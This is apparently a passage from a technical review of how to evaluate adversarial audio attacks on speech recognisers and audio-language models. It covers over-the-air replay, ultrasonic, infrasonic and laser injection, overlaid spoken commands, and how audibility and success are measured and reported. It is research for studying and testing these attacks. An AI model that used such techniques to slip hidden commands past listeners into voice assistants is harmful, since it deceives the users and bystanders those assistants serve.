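As the phone moves away, echoes and room noise make up more of what it records. Lower volume alone does not explain why distance harms these attacks, because DeepSpeech's transcript stayed the same when Chen and colleagues made a whole file louder or quieter.

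Echoes may also explain part of the poor results in 2023. Ettenhofer and colleagues designed two of their four attacks to survive changing rooms, using a neural network to simulate a new set of rooms at every step. In simulated rooms, one of these attacks made the recogniser output exactly "please open the door" 86% of the time. In a real office, with a Dockin loudspeaker 0.5 metres from a Blue Yeti microphone, it never produced that phrase. Across four target phrases, the word error rate against the target was 94.8% at 0.5 metres, 97.6% at 2 metres and 99.0% at 3 metres. The researchers suspected that the simulation lacked something important, perhaps the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone.

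Simulating only rooms where sound takes 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to fade, which was probably close to the fade time in the real office, improved the attack. It then produced the exact phrase 8.4% of the time. This range was chosen by testing several in that office, so an attacker without access to the room would probably do worse.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested current audio-language models against ten kinds of attack, including ultrasound, distorted speech and commands in a foreign language. At 0.5 metres, the average success rate fell from 69% with the source directly in front of the device to 28% at 90 degrees. Some attacks still succeeded about half the time from the side against some models. The averages don't show how quickly any one kind of attack weakens with angle, because they combine very different sounds, and ultrasound travels in a much narrower beam than speech.

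There is less evidence for longer distances. The paper reports whether the foreign-language attack succeeded against three models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and it did in 10 of the 12 cases. The attack failed against one model at 3 metres but succeeded at 4 and 5, which suggests that chance played a part. The paper describes these as individual cases, not a full statistical test.

It also examined how much of the user's speech the attack overlapped, using 2,000 mixed files instead of playing the sounds in a room. As the overlap increased, attack success stayed level or rose, but the assistants' success at the user's own task fell sharply, often to below 20% when the attack covered more than three-quarters of the user's speech. A person who didn't hear the attack might therefore still notice from the assistant's response that something was wrong.

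### The clean-replay control

A recogniser may make mistakes on any recording that has passed through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. To find out how many errors come from the attack, researchers can run a clean-replay control, in which they play the clean recording through the same equipment, at the same volume and from the same position.

Liao and colleagues played clean and attacked versions of 100 English recordings from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones, keeping the volume fixed. The word error rate was 7.45% for the clean versions and 78.23% for the attacked ones, so the equipment and the room account for few of the errors. If the clean versions had produced a 60% error rate in an echoing hall, 78% would have been much weaker evidence for the attack.

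This control covers one volume and one layout. Liao and colleagues leave other rooms, distances, volumes and noise levels to future work. The phone might clip at a higher volume, and room noise might cause more errors at a lower one, so each new setting would need its own clean replay.

Their attack needs another control because it rebuilds the whole recording with a vocoder, which alone could cause recognition errors. When they removed the part of the search that aims to cause errors and tested the rebuilt speech from files, the word error rate was only 6.6%. Replaying such recordings through the loudspeaker would show whether the vocoder remains harmless in a room.

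For an attack with a target phrase, a clean replay is mainly useful for explaining failures. A recogniser is very unlikely to transcribe clean music as "open the door" by chance, so a success needs little further proof. But if an attack fails at 8 metres, playing a clean recording of speech from the same spot would show whether the recogniser could transcribe any speech at that distance.

A baseline also helps readers avoid overinterpreting small changes in the error rate. In the 2023 office tests, an attack with no protection against room effects had a word error rate of 98.96% against its target phrases. According to Ettenhofer and colleagues, this attack did not work at all, and its rate was below 100% only because some original sentences happened to resemble the targets. The room-robust attack did no better at 3 metres, where its rate was 99.0%.

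Replay tests of attacks on speaker verification also need to replay clean recordings of both the wrong speaker and the right speaker. If the system accepts the wrong speaker's clean recording after replay, acceptance can't be credited to the attack. If it rejects the right speaker's clean recording, replay has lowered scores in general, which could explain part of the attack's lower success rate. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system would reject the wrong speaker's clean recording after replay, but they report success rates only for the attacks. False acceptances probably explain little of the 33.5% success rate against RawNet, since RawNet's error rate on clean files was about 1%. Replays of the right speaker would be more informative, because they would show how much of the drop from 100% comes from a general fall in scores.

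### Robustness and audibility

Several of these studies suggest that attacks designed to work when played aloud in a room are easier to hear. The 2023 comparison tests this most directly because it applied four methods to the same recordings. The error rates below measure how much the transcript differs from the target phrase, so lower rates are better for the attacker.

| Clip | SNR | Error rate, simulated rooms | Error rate, office at 0.5 m | Judged clean by listeners |
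|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | | 82% |
| Basic attack | 22.7 dB | 100% | 99.0% | 14% |
| Room-robust | 15.6 dB | 36.5% | 94.8% | 2% |
| Masked | 7.1 dB | 100% | 99.95% | 36% |
| Masked and room-robust | 3.6 dB | 26.4% | 97.4% | 6% |

(The paper's own table of office results appears to swap the labels of the room-robust and masked attacks. The figures above follow its text and its other tables.)

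Making the attacks robust to rooms cut the share of clips that listeners judged clean from 14% to 2% without masking and from 36% to 6% with it. Each of these percentages comes from 50 answers, two from each of 25 people, but the drop is large in both cases. Ranking the basic and masked attacks by SNR would have given the wrong order, because the masked attack had a much stronger perturbation but listeners judged it clean more often. When listeners heard a masked clip next to its original, they called the two identical 44% of the time, compared with 90% for pairs that were identical and 0% for the basic attack.

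The trade-off between range and sound quality also appears in the two versions of the 2020 attack. The longer-range version had a mel-cepstral distance of 22.5 on music and 27.9 on speech, compared with 18 and 24.2 for the better-sounding one. Chen and colleagues then asked 50 volunteers to judge single clips after hearing the originals again. The volunteers mistook the longer-range version for an original 19.5% of the time when it contained speech, and the better-sounding version 39.4% of the time. They judged real originals to be originals 88.9% of the time.

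Both versions were therefore fairly easy to notice, although the paper claims an imperception rate of up to 99.5%. That figure is the share of noticeably different clips in which volunteers heard no change in the words. When volunteers compared attacked clips directly with the originals, they reported some difference for about 88% to 98% of the attacked clips, mostly noise that they blamed on poor equipment.

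The evidence from 2018 is weaker. Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal in Yakura and Sakuma's clips, but the survey included no clean clips to show how often people say this about ordinary music. More people heard something abnormal in the clip with the highest SNR (11 of 25 at 13.4 dB) than in one at 9.3 dB (9 of 25), but with so few people per clip, that difference could easily be chance.

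Attacks that must work in a room are more audible than attacks that only have to work as files, but a better model of playback can make them quieter. Without simulated echoes, Yakura and Sakuma needed SNRs of about −4 dB to make "hello world" work over the air. With simulated echoes, they reached 9.3 dB for one song and 11.8 dB for the other, so the perturbation had less than a twentieth of the power. Wang and colleagues likewise doubled their success against RawNet without raising the limit on the perturbation.

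Wang and colleagues assumed that this limit, a maximum norm of 0.01, kept the perturbation inaudible, but they gave no listening results to support this. For speech with an RMS of 0.1, the limit guarantees an SNR of only 20 dB, and less for quieter speech.

Most listening tests used the audio clips rather than the sound in the room where the attack took place. Liao and colleagues found that ten volunteers could not tell 86% of attacked clips from the clean versions, and heard no significant distortion in 92% of attacked clips played alone. The volunteers also transcribed the attacked speech with a word error rate of 5.47%. These are good results for the attack as a file, but playback through a loudspeaker could make its remaining faults less or more obvious, and the replay test did not measure which.

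*Piggybacking on Perception* tested attacks under more realistic conditions. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory asked a phone assistant to check the weather and plan a route while an attack played nearby. They did not know when it would play or what it would sound like. Across 600 trials, they seldom noticed the ultrasonic attacks, which succeeded about 60% of the time. They often noticed distorted sounds such as pulses. When the attack used dialect or foreign speech, they might notice a voice but not understand the command. The study measured success and awareness in the same interactions, but only for one phone and a small group of people.

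### Missing source levels

The volume tests by Chen and colleagues show why an attack's reported distance means little without the playback level. They tested the reliable version at 5 metres and the better-sounding one at 3 metres, with background noise of about 35 dB SPL. At playback levels of 65 and 75 dB SPL, both succeeded almost every time. At 55 dB, the rates fell to about 90% and 82%, and at 45 dB both rates were low. Someone who tested only at 45 dB might have concluded that the attacks could not work at those distances.

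Background noise has a similar effect. With the attack at 75 dB and music playing at 50 dB, the better-sounding version succeeded about 60% of the time, while the reliable one still worked well. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two sound levels the SNR. It measures the whole attacked recording against the noise in the room, so it can't be compared with the SNRs in other papers, which measure the clean audio against the perturbation.

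Two papers could report ranges that differ by a factor of ten for the same file because one played it louder. Suppose an attack has to reach the microphone at 55 dB SPL. In a free field, a loudspeaker that produces 61 dB at 1 metre could deliver that level from 2 metres away, and one that produces 81 dB could deliver it from 20 metres. In a real room, echoes would probably stop the attack well before 20 metres, but the louder setup would still have a much longer range. It would also emit 100 times as much power and be much harder for people nearby to ignore.

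A stated playback level can leave the loudness of the source unclear if the measurement position is missing. In their noise tests, Chen and colleagues give the level as 75 dB SPL without saying where they measured it. If they measured it at a phone 5 metres from the loudspeaker, the free-field level at 1 metre would be 89 dB SPL, which is very loud for an attack meant to go unnoticed.

Their paper nevertheless compares its range with those of earlier attacks. It lists 6 metres and a 90% success rate for the reliable version, and 0.5 metres and 80% for Yakura and Sakuma. But Yakura and Sakuma tested only at 0.5 metres, so that figure doesn't establish their attack's maximum range. Their success rates also ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the strength of the perturbation and the clip. The comparison can't show how much of the difference in range comes from a better attack and how much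 from a louder loudspeaker.

Measuring the level at the microphone, as Szurley and Kolter did, avoids part of this problem because another laboratory can reproduce that level at any distance. That laboratory would still have to account for echoes, which Szurley and Kolter's chamber was built to remove.

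## Attacks without a suitable clean reference

Subtracting an original recording from an attacked one of the same length always gives a difference, δ, but δ is useful only if it corresponds to a sound that the attack adds. When an attack adds echo to a recording, rebuilds it or replaces it, people may not hear δ as a separate sound. Other attacks add sound at frequencies people can't hear, a light signal, or a voice that people may hear plainly. In each case, researchers need a measure other than the usual SNR.

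| Kind of attack | Problem with SNR against the original | What to measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Added echo | Ordinary echo counts as perturbation | Difference from the original and from a copy with ordinary echo |
| Reconstructed audio | Reconstruction errors mix with the attack | Reconstruction and attack separately |
| Newly generated sound | There is no original | Whether people recognise the intended kind of sound |
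| Infrasound or ultrasound | Inaudible energy counts like any other | Unweighted level in a stated frequency band, and any audible by-products |
| Light | The perturbation is not a sound | Optical power at the microphone |
| Overlaid speech | The ratio doesn't show what people notice or understand | Loudness increase, detection and word recognition |

### Added echo

Chen and colleagues report an SNR of 29.27 dB for speech with AudioHijack, their echo-like attack on audio-language models. They measured it against a copy of the speech with the ordinary echo of a real room, so the difference between the attacked speech and that copy has about 1/850 of the power of the speech. Because the copy already includes echo, the SNR doesn't measure how far the attacked speech is from the original.

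Suppose the echo has a tenth of the power of the direct speech. Without the attack, the echoed copy would have an SNR of about 10 dB against the original, and adding the attack would lower it by less than 0.1 dB. If the room response also delayed the direct speech by a few milliseconds, the SNR could fall to about −3 dB, although nobody would hear the delay. An SNR against the original would therefore mostly measure the echo and the delay.

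The right reference depends on what the listener knows. Someone who hears a meeting recording for the first time will expect some echo, so the echoed copy is a fair comparison. Someone who knows the original may notice at once that the room sounds different. Chen and colleagues ran no listening tests. An ABX test against the echoed copy would show whether people can hear what the attack adds to ordinary echo, and one against the original would show whether they can hear any change.

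They also tested attacks that add a perturbation in the usual way, and measured those against the original recording. The better of these reached an SNR of 22.15 dB on speech, about 7 dB below AudioHijack. On music the gap was only 2.9 dB. These gaps don't show that AudioHijack stays closer to the original, because it was measured against the echoed copy. The same problem affects the PESQ scores for speech, 3.16 for AudioHijack and 2.23 for the other attack, since any loss of quality from the echo itself would not lower AudioHijack's score. The search for the attack also penalised distance from the echoed copy, so AudioHijack's high SNR against that copy is partly by design.

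### Reconstructed audio

Some attacks alter a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, and then rebuild a waveform from it. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* to fool programs that identified musical genres. For the more detailed of their two kinds of spectrogram, they kept the original phases and could rebuild clean music almost perfectly. The other kind, a mel spectrogram, summarised the sound in 64 frequency bands, and a program had to estimate the phases.

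They measured the attacks against music rebuilt from the unaltered spectrogram:

| Spectrogram | Rebuilt clean music against the original | One-step attack against rebuilt music | Repeated attack against rebuilt music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with original phases | Over 90 dB | 14.62 dB | 20.19 dB |
| Mel, with estimated phases | 8.71 dB | 42.69 dB | 44.21 dB |

The mel versions seem far cleaner on the attack figures alone because those figures leave out most of the noise that was in the music before the attack. The reference and the attacked version both contained that noise, so subtracting one from the other largely removed it. Based on the averages, the reconstruction error had roughly 2,500 times the power of the one-step attack. Koerich and colleagues called the high SNRs "quite misleading" for this reason. The 8.71 dB figure is an imperfect guide too, because SNR counts phase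 errors that people may not hear, and the results varied widely between recordings.

Four listeners then compared clean and attacked versions of songs through a desktop computer's loudspeakers. On average they noticed a difference in every pair, though most described it as a small background noise that did not affect the genre. Though small, the test is enough to show that some people could hear the attacks. The paper had cited Du and colleagues' 20 dB rule, and one of its attacks averaged just over that level.

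A study of reconstructed audio needs three recordings: the original, a clean reconstruction and an attacked reconstruction. Comparing the original with the clean reconstruction measures the damage from reconstruction, and comparing the two reconstructions measures what the attack adds. If a service reconstructs everyone's audio, for example to compress it, the clean reconstruction is the fair reference because people would hear its faults even without an attack. If only the attacker reconstructs the audio, those faults are part of the attack, so the original is the right reference.

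### Newly generated sounds

Torp and colleagues tested ordinary perturbations and newly generated sounds in the same paper. The perturbations had SNRs of about 28 to 39 dB. SNR can't be calculated for the generated sounds because they have no original, so Torp and colleagues checked whether each one still belonged to its intended category.

Torp and colleagues generated ten candidates for each attack. They used two audio models, OpenBEATs and AudioMAE++, to score how likely each candidate was to belong to the source recording's category. They chose these models because their design and training differ from those of the models under attack, which makes it less likely that one sound would fool both. They kept only candidates that at least one of the two models classified with at least 90% confidence, and from these they selected the strongest attack. For source recordings with captions instead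 of category labels, they used the two models to compare embeddings of the generated and source sounds, and required a similarity of at least 0.90.

The two judges were about 89% and 90% accurate on a collection of real recordings with 50 categories, and both were about 85% accurate on city sounds. Accepting a sound when only one judge is confident is lenient. If each judge wrongly passed 5% of unrecognisable sounds, and their errors were unrelated, nearly 10% would pass at least one judge but only 0.25% would pass both.

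The generator may also produce less recognisable sounds without an attack. One of the models under attack correctly classified 90% of real recordings in the 50-category collection, but only 62% of the generator's sounds with the adversarial guidance turned off. A listening test should therefore include real recordings, generated sounds without the attack and generated sounds with it. Listeners could name the category of each sound and rate how natural it seemed. Torp and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic check doesn't establish what people would hear, and leave a listening study to future work.

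They also ran their replay test outdoors, in a noisy part of Hollywood on a Friday evening, again with the microphone 18 inches from the loudspeaker. When an iPhone recorded the generated sounds, the audio-language model Audio Flamingo 2 chose the attacker's category 18% to 19% of the time, compared with 1.25% to 11.8% for ordinary perturbations.

Torp and colleagues gave neither the playback level nor the street noise level, so the test shows that the attack can survive replay but not how strong it was. In a free field, the sound would be about 21 dB weaker 5 metres from the loudspeaker than at 18 inches, and street noise might mask it there. For newly generated sounds, the level also affects how believable they are. A gunshot no louder than conversation may seem to come from a television. Reporting the sound pressure level at a stated distance, or the sound exposure level for a short sound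 such as a gunshot, would show how strong the attack was without needing a clean reference.

### Frequencies outside normal hearing

A 10 Hz tone at 100 dB SPL has 100 times the sound pressure of conversation at 60 dB SPL. A-weighting subtracts about 70 dB at that frequency, so an A-weighted reading would be about 30 dBA, the level of a quiet room. Infrasound and ultrasound are best measured by the unweighted level in a stated band, such as "100 dB SPL from 5 to 20 Hz at 1 metre", using a microphone calibrated for those frequencies.

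SNR can mislead whether or not it includes inaudible frequencies. If speech and infrasound have equal power in a file, the SNR is 0 dB even if nobody can hear the infrasound. If a researcher counts only audible frequencies and the perturbation has no energy there, the SNR has no finite value because its denominator is zero. Neither result gives the physical strength of the attack.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, tested perturbations between 5 and 20 Hz on audio-language models. They reported an audible noise ratio, the share of the perturbation's energy between 20 and 8,000 Hz:

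audible noise ratio = 100 × E(20 to 8,000 Hz)/E(all frequencies).

The ratio was 0.06% to 0.08% for their attack and over 98.9% for the attacks and noises they compared it with. All the perturbations had the same RMS, so the ratio reflects which frequencies contain the energy, not the total amount. A share of 0.07% is about 32 dB below the total. If the whole perturbation reached a listener at 110 dB SPL, the part above 20 Hz would be at about 78 dB. People might not hear it if all of it were just above 20 Hz, where hearing is poor, but at 1,000 Hz it would be louder than conversation.

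The paper gives the RMS as 4 without saying what scale it uses. On the 16-bit scale, that is 78 dB below full scale. If the samples are fractions of full scale, it is 12 dB above full scale, and an ordinary audio file would clip.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 112 people to rate how noticeable the noise was, from 1 (completely imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). The attack averaged 1.33 and clean audio 1.17. The listeners used conventional headphones or loudspeakers, which usually reproduce such low frequencies weakly, so they may have received little of the perturbation. The ratings are good evidence of what people notice when the file is played on everyday equipment, but not of what they would notice near a source strong enough to affect a microphone. The researchers only simulated what the microphone would receive. They note that 20 Hz is a conventional limit and that an ordinary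 laptop or phone loudspeaker might not produce the level required.

The microphone can also distort the measurement because its sensitivity varies with frequency. If a phone is 30 dB less sensitive at 10 Hz than at 1,000 Hz, a 10 Hz tone that appears to be at 60 dB in the recording was at 90 dB in the air. Estimating an attack's physical strength from a recording therefore requires knowing the microphone's response at the attack's frequencies.

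Even if the intended signal is inaudible, the equipment can produce sounds that people hear. A loudspeaker that distorts a 15 Hz tone adds sound at 30, 45 and 60 Hz. Distortion of two ultrasonic tones at 25,000 and 26,000 Hz can create a third tone at their difference, 1,000 Hz. If the ultrasound is at 100 dB SPL and this third tone is 40 dB weaker, the third tone is at 60 dB SPL, as loud as conversation. A tone that starts or stops suddenly can click, and strong infrasound can rattle a window.

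These by-products may be absent from the audio file, but researchers can look for them by measuring the audible frequencies at the listener's seat with the attack on and off. A listening test in the same room, with the real source at full strength, would show whether people notice any sound that remains.

### Light

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LaserAdv*, attacked speech recognisers of the time by shining a laser at a microphone. Changes in the brightness of the light altered the microphone's output as sound would. The speech reached the microphone through the air in the usual way, so the recording was

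y = Hₐ(x) + Hᵤ(δ) + n,

where Hₐ is the effect of the sound path on the speech, Hᵤ is the effect of the light path on the perturbation, and n is noise from both.

The perturbation is never a sound in the room, so it has no sound pressure level, with or without A-weighting. It does have an SNR in the recording, but that depends on how strongly the microphone responds to light, so the same perturbation could give quite different SNRs on two phones. One microphone's output also fell with frequency, from 1.02 volts at 100 Hz to 0.2 volts at 4,000 Hz, a loss of 14 dB.

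Optical power, in milliwatts, measures the strength of the laser. Zhang and colleagues measured it with a laser power meter and found that the attack succeeded 10% of the time at 2.5 milliwatts and 100% of the time at 5 milliwatts. Five milliwatts is almost 400 times the sound power of a small source that produces 60 dB SPL at 1 metre, but this ratio does not measure loudness, even though both powers are in watts.

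The microphone may also receive less power than the laser emits. If the beam has spread so that only a tenth of it passes through the opening, a 5-milliwatt laser delivers 0.5 milliwatts. A report should therefore give the power at the microphone, or the size of the spot there, along with the wavelength, angle and distance. The distance rules for sound don't apply to lasers. When the researchers moved their sources from 0.5 to 5 metres away, the recorded signal fell to 7% of its original strength for a loudspeaker but only to about 67% for the laser. In long-range tests, the success rate was 100% at 40 metres, 65% at 100 metres and 15% at 120 metres.

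An inaudible attack may still be visible, which a listening test would not detect. The laser's 650-nanometre light was red, so a person near the phone might see a red spot on it.

### Overlaid speech

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) tests an attack that mixes a synthetic voice into a video's soundtrack. The voice states a wrong answer to a question a model is asked about the video. The expression x + δ describes this attack exactly, and the researchers did not require the voice to be inaudible. An SNR would measure the voice's strength relative to the soundtrack, but not whether viewers notice the voice, take it for narration or understand the words.

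Sixteen people rated videos with the voice at seven volumes. The volume is a number that multiplies the voice's samples, so a volume of 2 is 32 dB stronger than one of 0.05. Chen and Ghadiyaram compared the ratings with the answers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes video and sound:

| Volume | Ratings in which people noticed the voice | Ratings in which people understood every word | Model gave the attacker's answer |
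|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

With the voice muted, the model gave the attacker's answer 18.3% of the time. At a volume of 0.25, listeners reported hearing a voice in most ratings but understanding all of it in hardly any, so detection and word recognition need separate scores.

The percentages suggest that each volume received only 22 or 23 ratings. If so, and if the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for how often raters noticed the quietest voice runs from about 10% to 43%. The volume setting is also hard to apply to other videos, because a voice at 0.25 may be obvious over a quiet interview and inaudible over a football crowd.

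Loudness increase measures how much the overlay changes the track as a whole. If the voice and the soundtrack are unrelated, their powers add, and the rise in level is

10 log₁₀(1 + P(voice)/P(soundtrack)).

A voice as strong as the soundtrack raises the overall level by 3 dB. A voice 10 dB weaker raises it by only 0.4 dB, but viewers may still hear it clearly, especially in pauses. A small increase is therefore poor evidence that viewers won't notice the voice. Measuring the rise in short stretches would show where the voice stands out.

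Broadcasters measure loudness in LUFS, a scale that adjusts for the ear's sensitivity to different frequencies and leaves out very quiet passages. The difference in LUFS before and after mixing the voice into the soundtrack is a better estimate of the change in loudness than the difference in raw power. If a video site adjusts every clip to the same loudness, the increase disappears, but the voice remains just as strong relative to the soundtrack.

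Word recognition is the share of the added words that listeners write down correctly, so unlike the ratings above, it captures partial understanding. A loud overlay can cover the original dialogue, so a transcription test should score the original words too.

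## Relating audibility to attack success and reporting both

Many papers summarise an attack with one success rate and one SNR. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025), for example, counts exact matches in 90 trials and treats a higher SNR as meaning a less perceptible attack. These two numbers don't show whether the attack would still work at half the amplitude, or whether a rival attack would succeed more often at a slightly higher level. The success rate is also uncertain. If 80% of 90 independent trials succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from 71% to 87%. It would probably be wider here, because the trials used only ten spoken commands.

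Attacks with the same SNR can also have very different success rates. Makarov and colleagues tried to make a noise-removal model output a sentence of the attacker's choice. Two versions of their attack had the same limit on the Euclidean norm and average SNRs of about 8 dB. Without a masking constraint, the output had a word error rate of 0.15 against the attacker's sentence. With the strictest masking constraint, the rate was 1.37, so the transcript had more errors than the sentence had words. The first version usually worked and the second failed, but their SNRs alone would not show this difference.

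### Success at several levels

A curve of success against perturbation level gives much more information. Researchers can construct one as follows:

1. Choose a measure, such as SNR, and several levels, from one where the attack almost always fails to one where it almost always works.
2. Run the attack afresh at each level on the same recordings. Turning down a finished perturbation is quicker, but it may understate what an attack designed for the lower level could do.
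3. Measure the level that each finished perturbation actually has.
4. Calculate the success rate and its confidence interval at each level.
5. Repeat the test with unaltered recordings and with ordinary noise at each level.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends such curves and describes a shortcut. For each input, a program searches for the weakest perturbation that works. If Lᵢ is the level of that perturbation for recording i, and n is the number of recordings, the success rate at level L is

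S(L) = (number of recordings with Lᵢ ≤ L)/n.

An attack with no limit on its perturbation should eventually succeed every time, so the guidelines say to report how much distortion it needed instead of its success rate. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses the median distortion, the lowest level at which half of the attacks succeed. In audio, this is the highest SNR at which half of them succeed. Failed attacks have to be counted as needing more distortion than the highest level tested, because leaving them out would make an unreliable attack look quiet.

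The shortcut assumes that an attack that works at one level also works at every higher level. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found an exception among image models that read marks on ballots. One model's accuracy fell to zero when the attack could change each pixel by a quarter of the full range, but was 45% when the attack could use the whole range. A very strong audio perturbation might also work less well, for example because it clips, so testing several levels is safer.

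The curve also depends on how good the attack is, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem for image models by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They also found that rankings of defences at a single perturbation level are unstable. In one set of tests, changing the level moved 17 defences by at least five places.

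Curves can cross in audio too. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* compared an ordinary attack on speaker recognition with one that also limited changes to the spectrogram. The second attack had the advantage at small perturbations but lost it at large ones. To reduce the recogniser's accuracy to 40%, it had to change the waveform 1.25 times as much as the ordinary attack did, but the spectrogram only half as much. Which attack made the smaller change therefore depended on the measure as well as the level.

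### An invented example

Suppose that attack A adds a thin whistle and attack B adds a hiss that follows the speech. These success rates are invented:

| SNR | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 20% | 5% |
| 35 dB | 35% | 15% |
| 30 dB | 50% | 45% |
| 25 dB | 60% | 80% |
| 20 dB | 65% | 95% |

A paper that tested only at 35 dB would rank A first, and one that tested only at 20 dB would rank B first.

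The ranking also depends on the success rate at which the attacks are compared. By interpolation, A reaches 30% success at about 36.7 dB and B at 32.5 dB, so A needs the weaker perturbation. A reaches 60% at 25 dB and B at 27.9 dB, so B needs the weaker perturbation at that rate. The attacks can't be compared at 80%, because A doesn't reach it in the range tested.

Now suppose that listeners answer correctly in 60% of ABX trials both when A has an SNR of 38 dB and when B has an SNR of 27 dB. At this level of audibility, A succeeds about 26% of the time and B about 66%. B is therefore the better attack for someone who wants to avoid notice, although A succeeds more often at every SNR of 30 dB or higher.

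Comparing attacks at equal audibility addresses the question behind most papers on stealthy attacks, but it requires listening tests of each attack at several levels. Comparing at equal success takes less work, and Schwarzer and colleagues did this for masking limits on a single clip. Two attacks reported by Hussain and colleagues raised Whisper's word error rate by almost the same amount, 0.972 and 0.959, but their scale-invariant SNRs were −11.48 and −1.77 dB. The second therefore needed about a ninth of the power relative to the soundtrack. The two were similarly successful only at disrupting transcription; the first was much worse at changing answers to questions about videos.

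### Two axes in speech enhancement

Makarov and colleagues measured success and impact separately in their evaluation of September 2025. For success, they compared the model's output with the attacker's sentence. For impact, they compared the attacked input with the original input. They used 100 pairs of recordings. With the masking tolerance fixed at 20 dB, the results for one model were:

| Limit on Euclidean norm | SNR | POLQA score of attacked input | Word error rate against attacker's sentence |
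|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.5 dB | 4.59 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 21.2 dB | 4.03 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 12.9 dB | 3.19 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 5.6 dB | 2.26 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.5 dB | 1.84 | 0.19 |

Most of the gain in success came between 32.5 and 12.9 dB. Strengthening the perturbation by a further 12 dB lowered predicted quality by 1.35 points with no clear gain in success. The last three error rates are too close to rank, since each has a standard error of about 0.1.

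The researchers used the same settings against a diffusion model, which builds its output in a series of partly random steps. With a norm limit of 10, the error rate was 0.80 and the SNR 7.9 dB, compared with 0.20 and 12.9 dB for the first model. The attack on the diffusion model was both less successful and more audible, so this model was harder to attack regardless of how one weighs success against audibility.

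The original input contained background noise, which could hide part of the perturbation. A perturbation at an SNR of 12.9 dB may therefore sound quite different in this recording than in clean speech.

### Success at a fixed SNR

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues instead held the SNR at 20 dB by scaling each perturbation against the speech in the three-second window it covered. A later step that kept the samples within range altered the perturbation slightly, but the measured SNR in one set of tests still averaged 20.03 dB, with a standard deviation of 0.02 dB.

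The same perturbation would have an SNR of about 26 dB over a whole 12.7-second file, the average length of their training recordings, if the speech were equally loud throughout.

Xie and colleagues counted how many recordings had their word error rate raised by at least a given amount. For the strongest version of the attack, the results were:

| Recordings | Number | Error rate without attack | Rise of at least 10 points | Rise of at least 100 points |
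|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 1,850 | 2% | 76.5% | 14.6% |
| Volunteers on ordinary microphones | 13,606 | 26% | 98.3% | 85.5% |

With audiobooks, the attack usually damaged the transcript but seldom ruined it, so a paper could report a success rate of 76.5% or 14.6% for the same audio, depending on which outcome it counted as success. At the same SNR, the attack ruined most transcripts of the volunteers' recordings, which were already hard for the recogniser to transcribe.

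The error rate under attack also depended on the method of averaging. It was 35.6% when the researchers pooled all the words in the audiobook recordings, and 49.6% (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 51.9%) when they gave each recording equal weight. The window covers a larger part of a short sentence, and short sentences count for more when each recording has equal weight.

An attacker in a live conversation could not set the SNR so precisely, because the speech to be covered has not been spoken yet. Xie and colleagues estimated that using the loudness of the previous three seconds would shift the SNR by 1.3 dB in the median case and by 3.4 dB or more in a tenth of cases.

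Other measures still varied when the SNR was fixed. Two versions of the attack, trained on different collections, both had an average SNR of 20.03 dB on the same audiobooks, but their maximum norms averaged 0.034 and 0.049. The study also included no listeners, so it compares attacks at equal relative power, not equal audibility.

### Ratios and products

Some papers combine success and audibility in one score. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* defines the transferability-perception ratio as

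TPR = m/(8 − SRS).

The match rate m is the share of attacked clips that make the attacker's own model and the target model give the same wrong answer. The speech regression score (SRS) predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how similar the speakers in two clips sound. The denominator is 1 for the best score and 7 for the worst.

Very different attacks can have the same ratio. For example, a hypothetical attack with a match rate of 20% and a perfect score of 7 gets 0.20, and so does one with a match rate of 80% and a score of 4. The second attack works four times as often but changes the voice much more.

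The number 8 in the formula also affects the ranking. An attack with a match rate of 24% and a score of 6 gets 0.12, which ranks it above an attack with a match rate of 10% and a score of 7, which gets 0.10. If the formula used 7.5 instead of 8, the ratios would be 0.16 and 0.20, and the second attack would rank higher.

The paper's results are hard to interpret from the ratio alone, because it doesn't show the speech quality behind each result. For attacks that used environmental sounds, with eight seconds of the target's speech available, the average match rate and the ratio were both about 0.25. The denominator must then have been about 1, which implies a nearly perfect speech regression score. The paper's finished attack, which also used environmental sounds but had a looser limit, averaged only 4.1 on that score when the two speakers had the same gender. At 4.1, a match rate of 0.25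 would give a ratio of 0.06. The difference in limits may explain the gap between the scores.

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, use a product. They studied detectors of computer-generated songs, along with programs that produce a map of which parts of a recording influenced the detector. Their attacks try to change the map without changing the detector's answer. The Audio Fragility Score for one recording is

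AFS = (1 − (C + T)/2) × I × Q.

C is the similarity between the maps before and after the attack, and T is the overlap between their most important parts. I is 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 if it changes. Q is the quality of the attacked audio, from 0 to 1.

A score of 0 can mean that the map did not change, that the detector's answer changed, or that the audio sounded terrible. A score of 0.4 can come from a modest change to the map with perfect audio quality (0.4 × 1) or a large change with mediocre quality (0.8 × 0.5).

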